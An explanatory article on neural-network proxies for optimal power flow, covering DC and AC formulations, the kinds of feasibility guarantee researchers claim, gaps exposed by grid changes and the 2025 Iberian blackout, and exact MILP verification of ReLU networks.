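# What learned power-grid optimization shows about formal guarantees for machine learning

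## What is a learned grid optimizer, and what would it mean to guarantee one?

Optimal power flow (OPF) means choosing how much electricity each power plant on a grid should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost and no equipment exceeds its limits. Grid operators solve versions of this problem around the clock. Over the past several years, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answer, because a trained network can respond in milliseconds while a conventional solver may need seconds. But the network's answer can overload a line or leave demand unmet. A smaller body of research therefore tries to prove how bad those violations can get, or to design the system so that they can't happen. Some proposals for making far more general AI systems safe depend on the same kind of proof, and the grid offers a way to test it on a problem that engineers understand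 well.

### What operators solve, and how often

Grids store very little energy, so production has to match consumption from moment to moment. Dispatch means telling each plant how much to produce. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of thirteen US states, calls on the lowest-cost generation first and sends plants a new output target in megawatts every five minutes. Texas also dispatches every five minutes. *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), a set of training slides from ERCOT, the state's grid operator, describes two kinds of limit used in each calculation. One is the highest and lowest output that each plant can sustain, which is refreshed every few seconds. The other is the capacity of the transmission network, which is reviewed in a security analysis before every run.

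A *bus* is a node of the grid, where lines, power plants or customers connect. The plants are called *generators*, and the demand at a bus is its *load*. A *line* joins two buses and overheats if it carries too much power. Line limits make dispatch harder than sorting plants by price, because electricity spreads over every available path instead of following a chosen line, and the cheapest plant may be behind a line that is already full.

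A computer can solve a single dispatch problem without much difficulty, but some applications require solving very many of them quickly. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) gives the example of real-time risk analysis, where an operator would run about a thousand simulations, each containing hundreds of dispatch problems. The operator would need to solve these hundreds of thousands of problems in seconds, roughly 100,000 times the speed of current solvers.

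### The equations

Most US electricity markets rest on DC-OPF, a linear approximation of the full problem. Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, write it in four lines. With $p$ for the generator outputs and $d$ for the loads, each a list with one entry per bus, the problem is to minimize

$$c^{\top} p$$

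subject to

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top} p = \mathbf{1}^{\top} d$$

$$p^{\min} \le p \le p^{\max}$$

$$|\Phi (p - d)| \le f^{\max}$$

The objective is to minimize total cost, the sum of each generator's output times its price. The first constraint sets total production equal to total demand, and the second keeps each generator within its range. The third keeps the flow on every line, in either direction, within that line's thermal limit. The matrix $\Phi$ holds the *power transfer distribution factors*, with a row for each line and a column for each bus. Each entry gives the share of an extra megawatt injected at the bus that flows on the line, assuming a fixed reference bus absorbs the megawatt. ERCOT calls these numbers shift factors in its slides.

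A toy grid shows how the constraints work. Identical lines join three buses, A, B and C, in a triangle. Customers at C need 90 MW. A plant at A charges 20 dollars per megawatt-hour and a plant at B charges 40. Two thirds of A's power flows directly to C and one third flows through B. B's power splits the same way, so the line from A to C carries $\tfrac{2}{3}p_A + \tfrac{1}{3}p_B$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the plants' outputs. Suppose that line can carry at most 50 MW and the other two have ample capacity. Plant A cannot supply all 90 MW, because that would put 60 MW on the line. The cheapest permissible dispatch is 60 MW from A and 30 MW from B, which costs 2,400 dollars an hour and loads the line to its limit.

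DC-OPF is simple because it ignores losses and reactive power, assumes that voltage angles are small, and fixes every voltage magnitude at 1 per unit. *Reactive power* is the part of the power that swings back and forth without doing net work but still takes up capacity and affects voltage. *Per unit* (pu) means a multiple of a fixed reference value for the grid. A bus at 1.05 pu is 5% above its nominal voltage, and with a power reference of 100 megavolt-amperes, 0.5 pu of active power is 50 MW.

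AC-OPF includes the physics that the linear version leaves out. It solves for a voltage magnitude and an angle at every bus, and both active and reactive power must balance there. The power leaving a bus depends on products of voltages, multiplied by sines and cosines of angle differences. Voltages and reactive outputs also have limits. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *ML-OPF-Bench* that this problem is nonconvex and NP-hard (roughly, nobody knows a fast method that works on every case), so operators often use the linear version instead. AC-OPF is still a model of the grid, and how much of safe operation it captures is a separate question.

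### A network in place of the solver

A *learned proxy* is a trained model that predicts the solution of an optimization problem from its inputs. In the simplest case, it takes in loads and predicts generator outputs. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) used networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. That last operation, $\max(0, x)$, is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU.

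The researchers created training data by drawing 100,000 random load patterns, with each load between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and running a conventional solver on each pattern. They stopped at 100% because DC-OPF often had no solution at heavier loads. They trained the network on 80% of these cases, adjusting its weights to reduce the mean squared error between its outputs and the solver's. The network predicts the output of every generator except one, which makes up any remaining difference between production and demand.

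We can write the toy grid's perfect proxy by hand. While the load $d$ at C stays below 75 MW, plant A can supply all of it. Beyond that point, each extra megawatt of demand requires A to produce one megawatt less and B to produce two more. So $p_A = d - 2\max(0, d - 75)$, which is a ReLU network with a single neuron. Suppose training places the bend slightly wrong, at 76.5 MW. At a load of 90 MW, the proxy then assigns 63 MW to A and 27 MW to B. Each figure is off by 3 MW and the total is still correct, but the line from A to C carries 51 MW, which exceeds its limit. A 3 MW error in the other direction would not have overloaded the line.

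The cheapest dispatch tends to sit at some limit, so any error in one direction violates that limit, but the usual training objective treats errors in both directions the same. *LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark for AC-OPF proxies, notes that mean squared error measures closeness to the optimum without directly enforcing feasibility. According to *DeepOPF+* (2020), infeasible predictions are a particular problem at high load, when more limits bind. Van Hentenryck writes in *Optimization Learning* (2025) that adding penalties for violations to the training objective reduces them, sometimes by a lot, but the result is still a regression and "almost always violates constraints on unseen instances."

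### Four claims that people call guarantees

Any guarantee needs a *specification*, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For a proxy, the specification consists of the constraints above and an *operating domain*, the set of inputs over which the guarantee is meant to hold, such as every load between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Researchers make at least four different claims about how well a proxy meets a given specification.

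The weakest guarantee is a good record on test data. Someone runs the proxy on cases it did not train on and reports the average violation or the largest one, called the *empirical maximum*. These figures describe only the cases tested. If a thousand test loads on the toy grid all happened to fall below 75 MW, the empirical maximum would be zero, even though the proxy breaks the line limit at every load above that. A similar effect can occur on larger grids. Liu and colleagues trained a plain network on DC-OPF for a 118-bus grid, and its prediction error was 0.711% under typical conditions but 78.020% on a heavily loaded, congested version of the same grid. The comparison is harsh because the second version also changed the operating limits, and the network's inputs did not include that change. But Chen and colleagues point out that real grids change too, with the set of running plants and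 the grid's layout typically shifting by the hour.

A probability bound goes further, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) defines the probability being bounded as the chance that a solution violates the constraint belonging to a new, unseen sample. Conformal prediction is a common way to bound it. The method works with any model and uses a set of calibration cases to measure how far off the model's predictions are. As *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) explains, it assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning roughly that their order doesn't matter. This assumption is mild by the standards of statistics but fairly strong for a grid whose demand and equipment keep changing. Even when it holds, failures can cluster in the busiest hours. If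 the toy grid's load exceeds 75 MW in 2% of hours, its proxy respects the line limit with 98% probability but fails in every one of those hours.

Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026), in *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?*, offer a certificate of this sort. They study DC-OPF with the requirement that the grid survive the loss of any single line, which can raise the number of constraints into the millions. Their shortcut enforces only the constraints that mattered in at least one training case, a median of five across 43 networks. The certificate bounds the probability that a new network configuration will need a constraint outside this set. The shortcut passed this test on large networks but failed it on a small, densely connected one. A learned alternative that chose constraints separately for each case violated limits on 4–5% of instances. *Neural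 Risk Limiting Dispatch in Power Networks* (2024) also proves a high-probability bound, for a neural dispatch method, but the bound is on excess cost, so it does not limit how far a dispatch may violate a constraint.

A *certified bound* is a proven upper limit on the *worst-case violation*, the largest violation that any input in the operating domain can cause, however unlikely that input is. For the toy proxy, over loads from 50 to 100 MW, the worst case is a 1 MW overload. An exact method would prove a bound of 1 MW, while a cruder one might prove only that the overload never exceeds 3 MW, which is true but less useful.

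A network can be called "verified" when its worst violation has a proven bound, even if that bound is above zero. Venzke and colleagues provide both kinds of result, zero and nonzero, on one 57-bus grid with a maximum load of about 1,250 MW. They proved that no load pattern in the domain could make their networks overload a line. For the generator limits, the proven worst-case violation averaged 23.7 MW over five trained networks.

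*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports formally verifying all operational constraints of AC-OPF proxies on grids of up to 793 buses. For the voltage-predicting network on the largest grid, Giraud and colleagues proved that no voltage strays more than 0.35 pu outside its limits and no generator's active power more than 4.66 pu. With the usual reference of 100 megavolt-amperes, 4.66 pu is 466 MW. A typical permitted voltage range runs from 0.90 to 1.10 pu, so the voltage bound is wider than the whole range. The largest voltage violation on test data was 0.05 pu, and the true worst case lies between that and 0.35 pu. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.35 pu bound might have to come down before widespread use. It is still far tighter than the 53 pu they could certify for a network trained without attention to the worst case, which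 is too loose to rule out anything of practical interest.

The fourth claim concerns each individual output and needs no proof about the network. A *runtime check* computes the line flows for one dispatch and compares them with the limits before anyone uses it. A *repair step* changes the dispatch. Chen and colleagues build one into their network that moves all generators proportionally toward their maximum or minimum until total production equals demand. They prove that this works whenever demand is above zero and below total capacity. *Real-Time Risk Analysis with Optimization Proxies* (2023) states that, with a further repair for reserve requirements, the repaired dispatch is feasible if and only if the dispatch problem is feasible.

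This is a strong result, but a dispatch can count as "feasible" here and still overload a line. The formulation follows US market practice in treating line limits as soft, so an overload only adds a penalty to the cost. The balance repair would leave the toy proxy's dispatch unchanged, because its total is correct, and the line would still carry 51 MW. Enforcing line limits as well takes more computation. When Liu and colleagues projected a network's predictions onto the full set of DC-OPF constraints for a 300-bus grid, violations fell to numerical precision and the time per case rose from about 0.5 to 11 milliseconds.

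### Cheap and feasible are different things

A dispatch is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. A feasible dispatch is optimal if no other feasible dispatch costs less. Researchers often judge proxies by the cost gap, the difference in cost between the predicted dispatch and the solver's, but this gap can be badly misleading.

Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested GridSFM, a pretrained model from Microsoft, on a synthetic 2,000-bus grid covering the footprint of Texas. After further training on 100 solved cases, the model had a median cost gap of 0.44%, but 24.1% of its predictions overloaded at least one line, and in the median case active power at the worst-balanced bus was off by 89 MW. Ipopt, the conventional solver used as the reference, left mismatches below 0.001 MW. Training on 1,000 cases reduced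 the overloads and the imbalance while the cost gap grew to 1.36%, although the model-selection procedure also changed between the two versions. On a second grid, modeled on South Carolina, every prediction from every version of the model caused at least one overload. Kemabonta and colleagues conclude that the model may be useful for giving a solver a starting point, but that getting a feasible answer still required the solver.

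A low cost can even be a sign that a dispatch violates a constraint. The toy proxy's dispatch costs 2,340 dollars an hour, 2.5% below the true optimum, because it uses more line capacity than exists. Liu and colleagues found that plain linear regression on a 300-bus DC-OPF problem came within 0.003% of the optimal cost, slightly below it, while still violating network limits. Because total cost sums over the whole dispatch, a misallocation between plants with similar prices barely changes it.

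A proof that a network's dispatch is close to the lowest cost likewise doesn't show that it respects generator limits. Venzke and colleagues computed worst-case bounds for both properties on a 118-bus grid. No load pattern in the domain could make the predicted dispatch more than 1.6% too expensive, measured against the cost of the fully loaded system. But some load pattern could make the dispatch exceed a generator's limit by 997.8 MW, on a grid whose maximum total load is 4,242 MW.

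Feasibility can also cost money. One approach trains the network on a problem with tightened limits, so that its ordinary errors stay within the real limits. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (2021) describes how more tightening makes feasibility easier to secure but the dispatch more expensive. If the toy proxy learned perfectly from cases with a 49 MW line limit, it would assign 57 MW to A at a load of 90 MW, which is safe but costs 2.5% more than necessary. Van Hentenryck proposes handling cost separately, with one model that returns feasible dispatches and a second that returns valid lower bounds on the optimal cost. The difference between a dispatch's cost and the lower bound is the most money that dispatch can be wasting.

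### Why the grid is a useful test

Most attempts to verify an AI system run into trouble before any proof begins, because nobody has specified what the system must do in a form that a proof could use. For a grid optimizer, the requirements are already equations. DC-OPF's constraints fit on three lines, and a computer can check any proposed dispatch against them with a few multiplications.

The networks are also small. Venzke and colleagues used networks with 150 hidden neurons, few enough for exact proofs on grids of up to 300 buses. GridSFM has about 15 million parameters, which makes it much larger than the networks in the proofs described above but far smaller than a modern language model.

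Finally, a conventional solver can produce the correct dispatch for almost any DC-OPF case and a good reference solution for most AC-OPF cases. Researchers can therefore generate as much training and test data as their computing resources allow, and measure how far a proxy falls short of the solver. If a guarantee is still weak or narrow under these conditions, the difficulty probably lies in the proof or the network, not in vague requirements or missing answers.

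## How completely do the grid's equations specify safe operation?

Some constraints in AC-OPF are physical laws, which determine what combinations of voltage, current and power can exist on a given grid. The others are limits that engineers and regulators set to exclude the combinations they consider dangerous. A proof about a proxy takes both as given, so any error or omission in them carries over to what it guarantees.

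### What the equations contain

Giraud and colleagues write the physics in terms of voltages. Each bus $n$ has a voltage with two components, $v_n^r$ and $v_n^i$, which together give its magnitude and angle. If $\mathbf{v}$ lists the voltages and $\mathbf{i}$ lists the currents entering the grid at each bus, then

$$\mathbf{i} = Y\mathbf{v}$$

The matrix $Y$ holds the grid's *admittances*, which measure how easily each line carries current. The entry for two buses is zero if no line joins them. Each row of this equation combines Ohm's law with Kirchhoff's current law, which requires the current entering a bus to equal the current leaving it. The active and reactive power entering at each bus follow from its voltage and current:

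$$p_n = v_n^r i_n^r + v_n^i i_n^i$$

$$q_n = v_n^i i_n^r - v_n^r i_n^i$$

The active and reactive power flowing from each bus into the network must equal local production minus local demand. The remaining constraints are limits on the active and reactive output of every generator, the voltage magnitude at every bus and the current on every line. Once the loads and voltages are known, a computer can calculate everything else and check it against the limits.

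By contrast, nobody can write an equation that holds for exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers who verify image classifiers usually prove a substitute property, for example that small changes to the pixels don't change the label. A classifier can have that property and still be consistently wrong.

Even for a grid, a proof may cover only some of the equations. Giraud and colleagues' bounds for their voltage-predicting networks don't establish that the predicted voltages deliver the right amount of power to each customer. A generator can absorb a mismatch at its own bus, but a bus with only loads has nothing to absorb it. On test data for the 793-bus grid, the network trained for better worst-case bounds predicted voltages that met, on average, about 85% of active demand and 72% of reactive demand at an individual load. Across the whole system, they met 98.7% and 97.5%,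 partly because errors at different buses cancel out.

### The linear model leaves out losses

Many proofs about proxies use DC-OPF, whose equations are wrong in a way that verification cannot fix. Baker (2019) proved in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* that no dispatch satisfies both DC-OPF and AC-OPF. The main argument concerns line losses. In DC-OPF, all the power that enters a line comes out at the other end, so adding up the balance equations for every bus cancels the flows and leaves total production equal to total demand. Real lines lose some power as heat, so AC-OPF requires production to exceed demand, and no set of generator outputs can meet both conditions.

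The proof assumes that loads draw fixed amounts of active and reactive power, that at least one line carries power, that the admittance matrix is symmetric, and that every line has positive resistance and reactance. Reactance is the part of a line's opposition to alternating current that doesn't turn power into heat. Baker considers these assumptions reasonable for most AC-OPF studies.

The result is less alarming than the title suggests. Baker points out that no dispatch is physically "AC infeasible", because power will always flow somehow. However, the grid ends up in a different state from the one the optimizer calculated. In practice, a designated generator often makes up the losses. Suppose the toy grid loses 1.8 MW in its lines when plant A produces 60 MW and plant B produces 30 MW. If A makes up the loss, roughly 1.2 MW of the extra power goes over the line from A to C, which was already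 at its limit.

Baker also argues that correcting for losses isn't enough, because DC-OPF's voltages and angles still violate the AC equations. This argument is weaker because it relies on every conductance term (the real part of an admittance) being positive. In a standard admittance matrix, the terms for other buses are negative, and they cancel the positive term for the bus itself when all voltages are equal and the angles are small. The contradiction Baker describes then disappears, though the angles from DC-OPF are still only approximate.

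A proof of zero overloads under DC-OPF applies to the linear estimate of each line's flow, and the actual flow can be higher. Extending the proof to the real line would require bounding how far the actual flow can exceed the estimate, then subtracting that bound from the line's limit as a safety margin.

Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, measured how much a DC-OPF dispatch has to change to satisfy the AC equations and limits. They searched for the smallest set of generators whose output has to change, and then for the cheapest way to change it. Across a standard library of test grids, these generators accounted for 15.6% of total capacity on average, and the repaired dispatch cost 1.10% more than solving AC-OPF directly. On one grid with 6,515 buses, 152 generators had to change output. These figures are estimates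 of a best case, since the search for the smallest set is heuristic and operators' own corrections may cost more. Dispatches from convex relaxations, which loosen the AC equations instead of linearizing them, needed slightly more adjustment but added less cost.

### A certificate applies to one grid

Replacing DC-OPF with AC-OPF removes this error, but a proof still assumes a particular grid layout. A perfect proxy for the toy grid could come with a proof that it never overloads a line. At a load of 90 MW, it assigns 60 MW to A and 30 MW to B. If the line between A and B goes out of service, all 60 MW from A has to travel directly to C on a line with a limit of 50 MW. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it only covers the grid with the line between A and B in service.

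A wrong line parameter can have the same effect and is harder to notice. Suppose the reactance of the line from A to C is 10% lower than the operator's records show. More power then flows through it, and the same dispatch puts 51.7 MW on the line. Operators usually know when a line is out and can stop relying on the certificate, but the proxy's inputs would not reveal an error in the records. Some lines tolerate very little inaccuracy of any kind. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, where an error of 0.01 pu in a predicted voltage changes the calculated current by about 50 pu.

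In *On the robustness of machine-learnt proxies for security constrained optimal power flow*, Popli, Davoodi and colleagues (2024) tested how proxies perform when the grid changes. They used a 60-bus model of the Swedish transmission network, with 22 loads and 23 sources of power, including a line from Norway. For each of nine sets of conditions, they solved about 10,000 cases and trained a neural network on 80% of them. Each neural network had two hidden layers of 150 neurons and took only the loads as inputs. The researchers then tested networks trained under one set of conditions on cases from another.

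They scored each output with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The table shows how the network trained under base conditions performed when one of those conditions changed.

| Change from the training conditions | Active-power outputs with $R^2$ of at least 0, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| More variation in the ratio of reactive to active demand | 13 |
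| Gas plants and imports from Norway cost two to three times as much | 13 |
| One line out of service in the south | 10 |
| One line out of service in the far north | 23 |
| A 720 MW generator offline | 17 |
| A 965 MW generator offline | 17 |

The two lines have the same capacity, 175 megavolt-amperes, yet losing the southern one ruined more than half of the predictions, while losing the other did little harm. Popli and colleagues attribute the difference to the southern line's location close to the main routes that carry power from north to south, where losing it changes the best dispatch considerably. In the generator tests, one of the six failures is probably just the unit that was switched off.

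The load pattern also affected accuracy. One network was trained only on cases where all loads rose and fell together. On new cases of that kind, its prediction of the flow from Norway was off by 1.5 MW on average. When the loads also varied individually, by about 7%, the average error rose to 90 MW. A network trained on the more varied loads largely avoided this problem and still did well on the simpler patterns.

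These tests show that a proxy can be very accurate on its own test set and useless after a single line outage. The networks couldn't detect the outage because their inputs didn't include the grid's layout. The tests measured accuracy, and none of the networks had a certificate, so the results don't show how many limits a proxy would violate on a changed grid. Popli and colleagues suggest that networks built around the grid's graph might cope better. But a proof for such a network has to cover every layout it might encounter, and there are 1,326 ways to lose two of the model's 52 transmission lines.

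### Choosing the operating domain

Researchers also decide which loads a proof covers. Giraud and colleagues let every load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The resulting set includes patterns that may never occur, such as one neighborhood at its peak while the next is at its minimum, and the worst case may be one of these. It also leaves out some real conditions, since demand on a mild spring night can easily fall below 60% of the yearly peak, and rooftop solar can reduce demand on the transmission grid further.

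If a load falls outside the domain, the certificate doesn't apply, and the proxy's result may be good or bad. This is the easiest failure of a proof's assumptions to guard against, because a computer can check whether the loads are inside the domain before anyone uses the proxy. If they are outside it, the operator needs a fallback, usually the conventional solver, and may need it most on the unusual days when a fast answer would be most valuable.

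A reported bound means little without the size of the domain it covers, because a guarantee looks better on a smaller domain. Giraud and colleagues gradually narrowed their domain toward the single point where every load is at 80%. For networks that predict generator settings, nearly all the bounds fell close to zero, and none stayed above 5% of its original value. For networks that predict voltages, large bounds remained even on tiny domains, because the verifier could only approximate the nonlinear equations that turn voltages into power.

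*Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* guarantees a feasible dispatch for every load in a fixed region, but it assumes that each of those loads has one and that the limits never change. If a plant goes offline and demand exceeds the remaining capacity, no dispatch can meet the specification.

### Equipment failures

Operators want the grid to stay within its limits now and, under the *N-1 criterion*, after losing any single major component. A dispatch can satisfy a specification that omits this criterion even if a single fault would cause an overload.

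The toy grid shows how much stricter N-1 is. At a load of 90 MW, it has a workable dispatch as long as nothing fails. But if the line from B to C fails, all 90 MW must reach C over a line that can carry only 50 MW. No dispatch can prevent this, so the grid has no solution under N-1 at that load.

Popli and colleagues' Swedish model includes 33 possible line failures and 19 generator failures. The optimization problem repeats the power-balance equations and the limits for the normal state and for each of these 52 failures, and it requires most generators to keep their planned output after a fault. Giraud and colleagues' proofs cover only the normal state. Extending them to single failures (the N-1 criterion) would mean proving bounds for each failure too, and the certificate would still not cover two failures in quick succession.

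### What happened in Spain and Portugal

All of these specifications compare one steady state of the grid with the limits. They leave out how the grid gets from one state to the next, how fast its equipment reacts and whether small disturbances die away. Giraud and colleagues leave to future work even simple limits on how quickly a generator can change its output. The research project that funded them reported in CORDIS's *Verified physics-aware machine learning to transform non-linear power system stability and optimization* that, as of April 2025, no method could verify neural networks for systems that involve differential equations, which describe change over time. That claim is too broad, because control engineering researchers have verified neural controllers on small systems of this kind, but the proofs for grid optimizers don't attempt it.

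The blackout of 28 April 2025 gives an idea of what the grid's equations leave out. Spain and Portugal lost power completely, which affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the blackout as the first event of its kind, in which rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another.

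In the half hour before the collapse, power on the peninsula oscillated twice. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by connecting lines and reducing exports, which also raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. Then from 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced. Absorbing reactive power holds voltage down, so when the plants produced less, they also absorbed less and the voltage rose.

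Just before 12:33, an overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada that was delivering 355 MW. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), slides on the panel's earlier factual report, gives the voltage on the transmission side as 417.9 kV. This is about 1.045 pu, below Spain's limit of 435 kV and Portugal's stricter limit of 420 kV. About twenty seconds later, another 1,650 MW disconnected within two seconds. Each loss removed more reactive absorption and pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last link to France.

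Checking voltages against the limits would not have caught the start of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Spain's upper limit of 435 kV is 1.0875 pu, within the 0.90 to 1.10 pu that test problems typically allow. But Spanish rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the limit left almost no margin before they could disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also called the disconnection that triggered the incident incorrect. An optimizer working from the official rules would therefore have had the wrong thresholds. DC-OPF could not have represented the problem, because it fixes every voltage at 1 pu.

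Timing mattered too. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. A steady-state model can treat those reactors as available because it leaves out the minutes needed to connect them. Duration also affects whether high voltage is officially a violation. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, notes that voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 pu for 16 seconds, which did not count because the threshold is 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations didn't violate any criterion either.

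Steady-state equations can still help guard against this kind of failure. AC-OPF includes both voltage and reactive power, and the panel found in simulations that larger reactive-power margins could have prevented the cascade. Engineers could add such a margin to the specification as a constraint. The panel's diagram of causes doesn't mention the dispatch calculation, and its findings don't establish whether a different dispatch would have avoided the blackout. But the case does show that a grid can satisfy its written limits a minute before it collapses, so proving that a proxy respects those limits doesn't prove that the grid is safe.

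### Ordinary solvers make these mistakes too

Conventional solvers are subject to these modeling errors too. A solver given the wrong line data returns the wrong dispatch, and a DC-OPF solver ignores losses no matter how precisely it solves the equations. Operators already correct the dispatch afterward to account for such errors. It would be unfair to reject a learned proxy for errors that the existing software shares.

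A proxy trained on AC-OPF might improve on an exact DC-OPF solution, because small errors in solving AC-OPF can matter less than the inaccuracy of the DC-OPF equations. When Johnson and Shin solved AC-OPF to a looser tolerance than usual, repairing the result involved generators with 6.1% of capacity, compared with 15.6% for an exact DC-OPF solution. They did not test learned proxies, however, and neural networks typically make errors far larger than even this looser tolerance allows.

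The learned component adds some risks of its own. Its prediction errors add to the errors in the grid model, so a proxy can break limits that the solver would have respected. When a line goes out, an operator can rerun the solver with a new admittance matrix, but a network that takes only loads as inputs needs new training and a new proof. Giraud and colleagues' largest voltage network took 28 hours to train with the worst-case penalty, while the layout of a real grid can change within an hour.

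A DC-OPF solver can report that the problem is infeasible if no dispatch satisfies the constraints. A standard proxy returns generator outputs for any loads it receives, without flagging loads that the grid cannot serve. An operator therefore needs to separately check the domain, the grid's current layout and the dispatch itself, even when the proxy comes with a proof.

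## How can the worst case over every input be computed?

Finding the worst-case violation is itself an optimization problem, but over loads instead of generator outputs. Verification searches for the load pattern that makes the network's dispatch break a limit by the most. If $D$ is the operating domain and $v(x)$ is the violation that the network causes at loads $x$, the task is to find

$$\nu^{*} = \max_{x \in D} v(x)$$

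Each limit has its own $v$. For a line, $v$ is the flow minus the line's capacity, or zero if the flow is within capacity. Testing can't establish the worst case, because the domain contains infinitely many load patterns. On a 118-bus grid with 99 loads, even testing only the combinations of each load's highest and lowest values would take $2^{99}$ runs, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$.

### A network with one neuron

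A very small case is enough to show how all the main methods work. A cheap remote generator serves a load of $d$ MW over a line that can carry 80 MW. A more expensive generator beside the load covers the rest. The load varies between 60 and 100 MW, so the correct local output is $\max(0, d - 80)$. Suppose that training produced something slightly different:

$$g = \max(0,\ 0.9d - 71)$$

The line then carries $f = d - g$.

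We can solve this one by hand. The neuron's input, $z = 0.9d - 71$, is negative for loads below 78.9 MW, so the local generator stays off and the line carries the whole load, which is under the 80 MW limit. Above 78.9 MW, the line carries $d - (0.9d - 71) = 0.1d + 71$, which passes the limit at a load of 90 MW and reaches 81 MW at a load of 100 MW. The worst-case violation is therefore 1 MW.

The calculation was easy because the network is linear once we know whether its neuron is on or off. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, or about $10^{45}$ for the 150-neuron networks that Venzke and colleagues verified. Many of these combinations never occur, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Fast and Complete* that the exact problem is NP-hard in general. Practical methods try to rule out large groups of combinations without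 checking each one.

### Soundness and completeness

Many verifiers answer a yes/no question, such as whether the flow stays at or below 82 MW for every load in the domain. They return "verified", "falsified" (with a load that breaks the limit) or "unknown".

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as true. It is *complete* if it settles every property, true or false, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, though useless. A program that returns "verified" whenever a thousand random loads pass is unsound, because an untested load could still violate the property.

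*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes complete from incomplete verifiers by the set of outputs each one checks. A complete verifier uses the exact set of outputs the network can produce, while an incomplete one uses a relaxation, which is a larger set that contains those outputs and others. If everything in the larger set is within the limit, so is every output of the network. If something in it breaks the limit, the network may or may not be able to produce that output, so the answer is "unknown".

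A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer every question only if it has unlimited time. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, it also leaves some questions unanswered when it has a deadline, although it can answer more of them with more time.

### An exact encoding with one binary variable per neuron

One exact method translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums inside the network are linear already, so only the ReLUs need translating. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ always lies between a lower bound $l < 0$ and an upper bound $u > 0$. Tjeng and colleagues express its output $g = \max(0, z)$ with a binary variable $b$, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

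$$g \ge 0, \qquad g \ge z, \qquad g \le u\,b, \qquad g \le z - l(1 - b)$$

The two values of $b$ reproduce the neuron's two states exactly. If $b = 0$, the first and third inequalities force $g$ to be zero, and the second then requires $z$ to be zero or negative. If $b = 1$, the second and fourth force $g$ to equal $z$, which cannot be negative.

In the example, $z$ ranges from $0.9 \times 60 - 71 = -17$ to $0.9 \times 100 - 71 = 19$. The solver maximizes $d - g - 80$ subject to the four inequalities, the equation for $z$ and the limits on $d$. It returns $d = 100$, $b = 1$ and $g = 19$, which gives an overload of 1 MW.

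Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, applied this encoding to power systems. Their networks labeled operating points as safe or unsafe. Around a point labeled safe, they searched all nearby points for the one where the margin of "safe" over "unsafe" was smallest. If that margin was positive, it proved that no nearby point could change the label. Venzke and colleagues later used the same encoding for OPF, but optimized the size of a violation instead of the margin between labels.

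If $l$ is zero or more, the neuron is always on, and if $u$ is zero or less, it is always off, so in either case it needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues could verify image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs partly because most neurons were fixed like this. Each of their proofs covered only small changes to one image, but a proof for a grid proxy usually covers the whole operating domain, where neurons are much more likely to switch between on and off.

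The proof is valid only if the bounds $l$ and $u$ are correct. If $u$ were set to 10 instead of 19 in the example, the inequalities would exclude every load above 90 MW. Those are exactly the loads that overload the line, so the solver would return a false proof that no overload is possible.

Venzke and colleagues use a sound method to calculate their bounds, but they simplify the problem by fixing any neuron that was always on or always off across their training and test cases. If such a neuron switches at an untested load, the encoding is wrong there and the reported worst case could be too low. This may never have happened, given the 100,000 sampled load patterns, but the samples can't rule it out.

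### Branch and bound

A solver rarely has to try every setting of the binary variables. To see how it avoids this, we can state the example's question in a different way: how far can the network's local output fall short of the correct local output? The shortfall is

$$s = \max(0,\ d - 80) - \max(0,\ 0.9d - 71)$$

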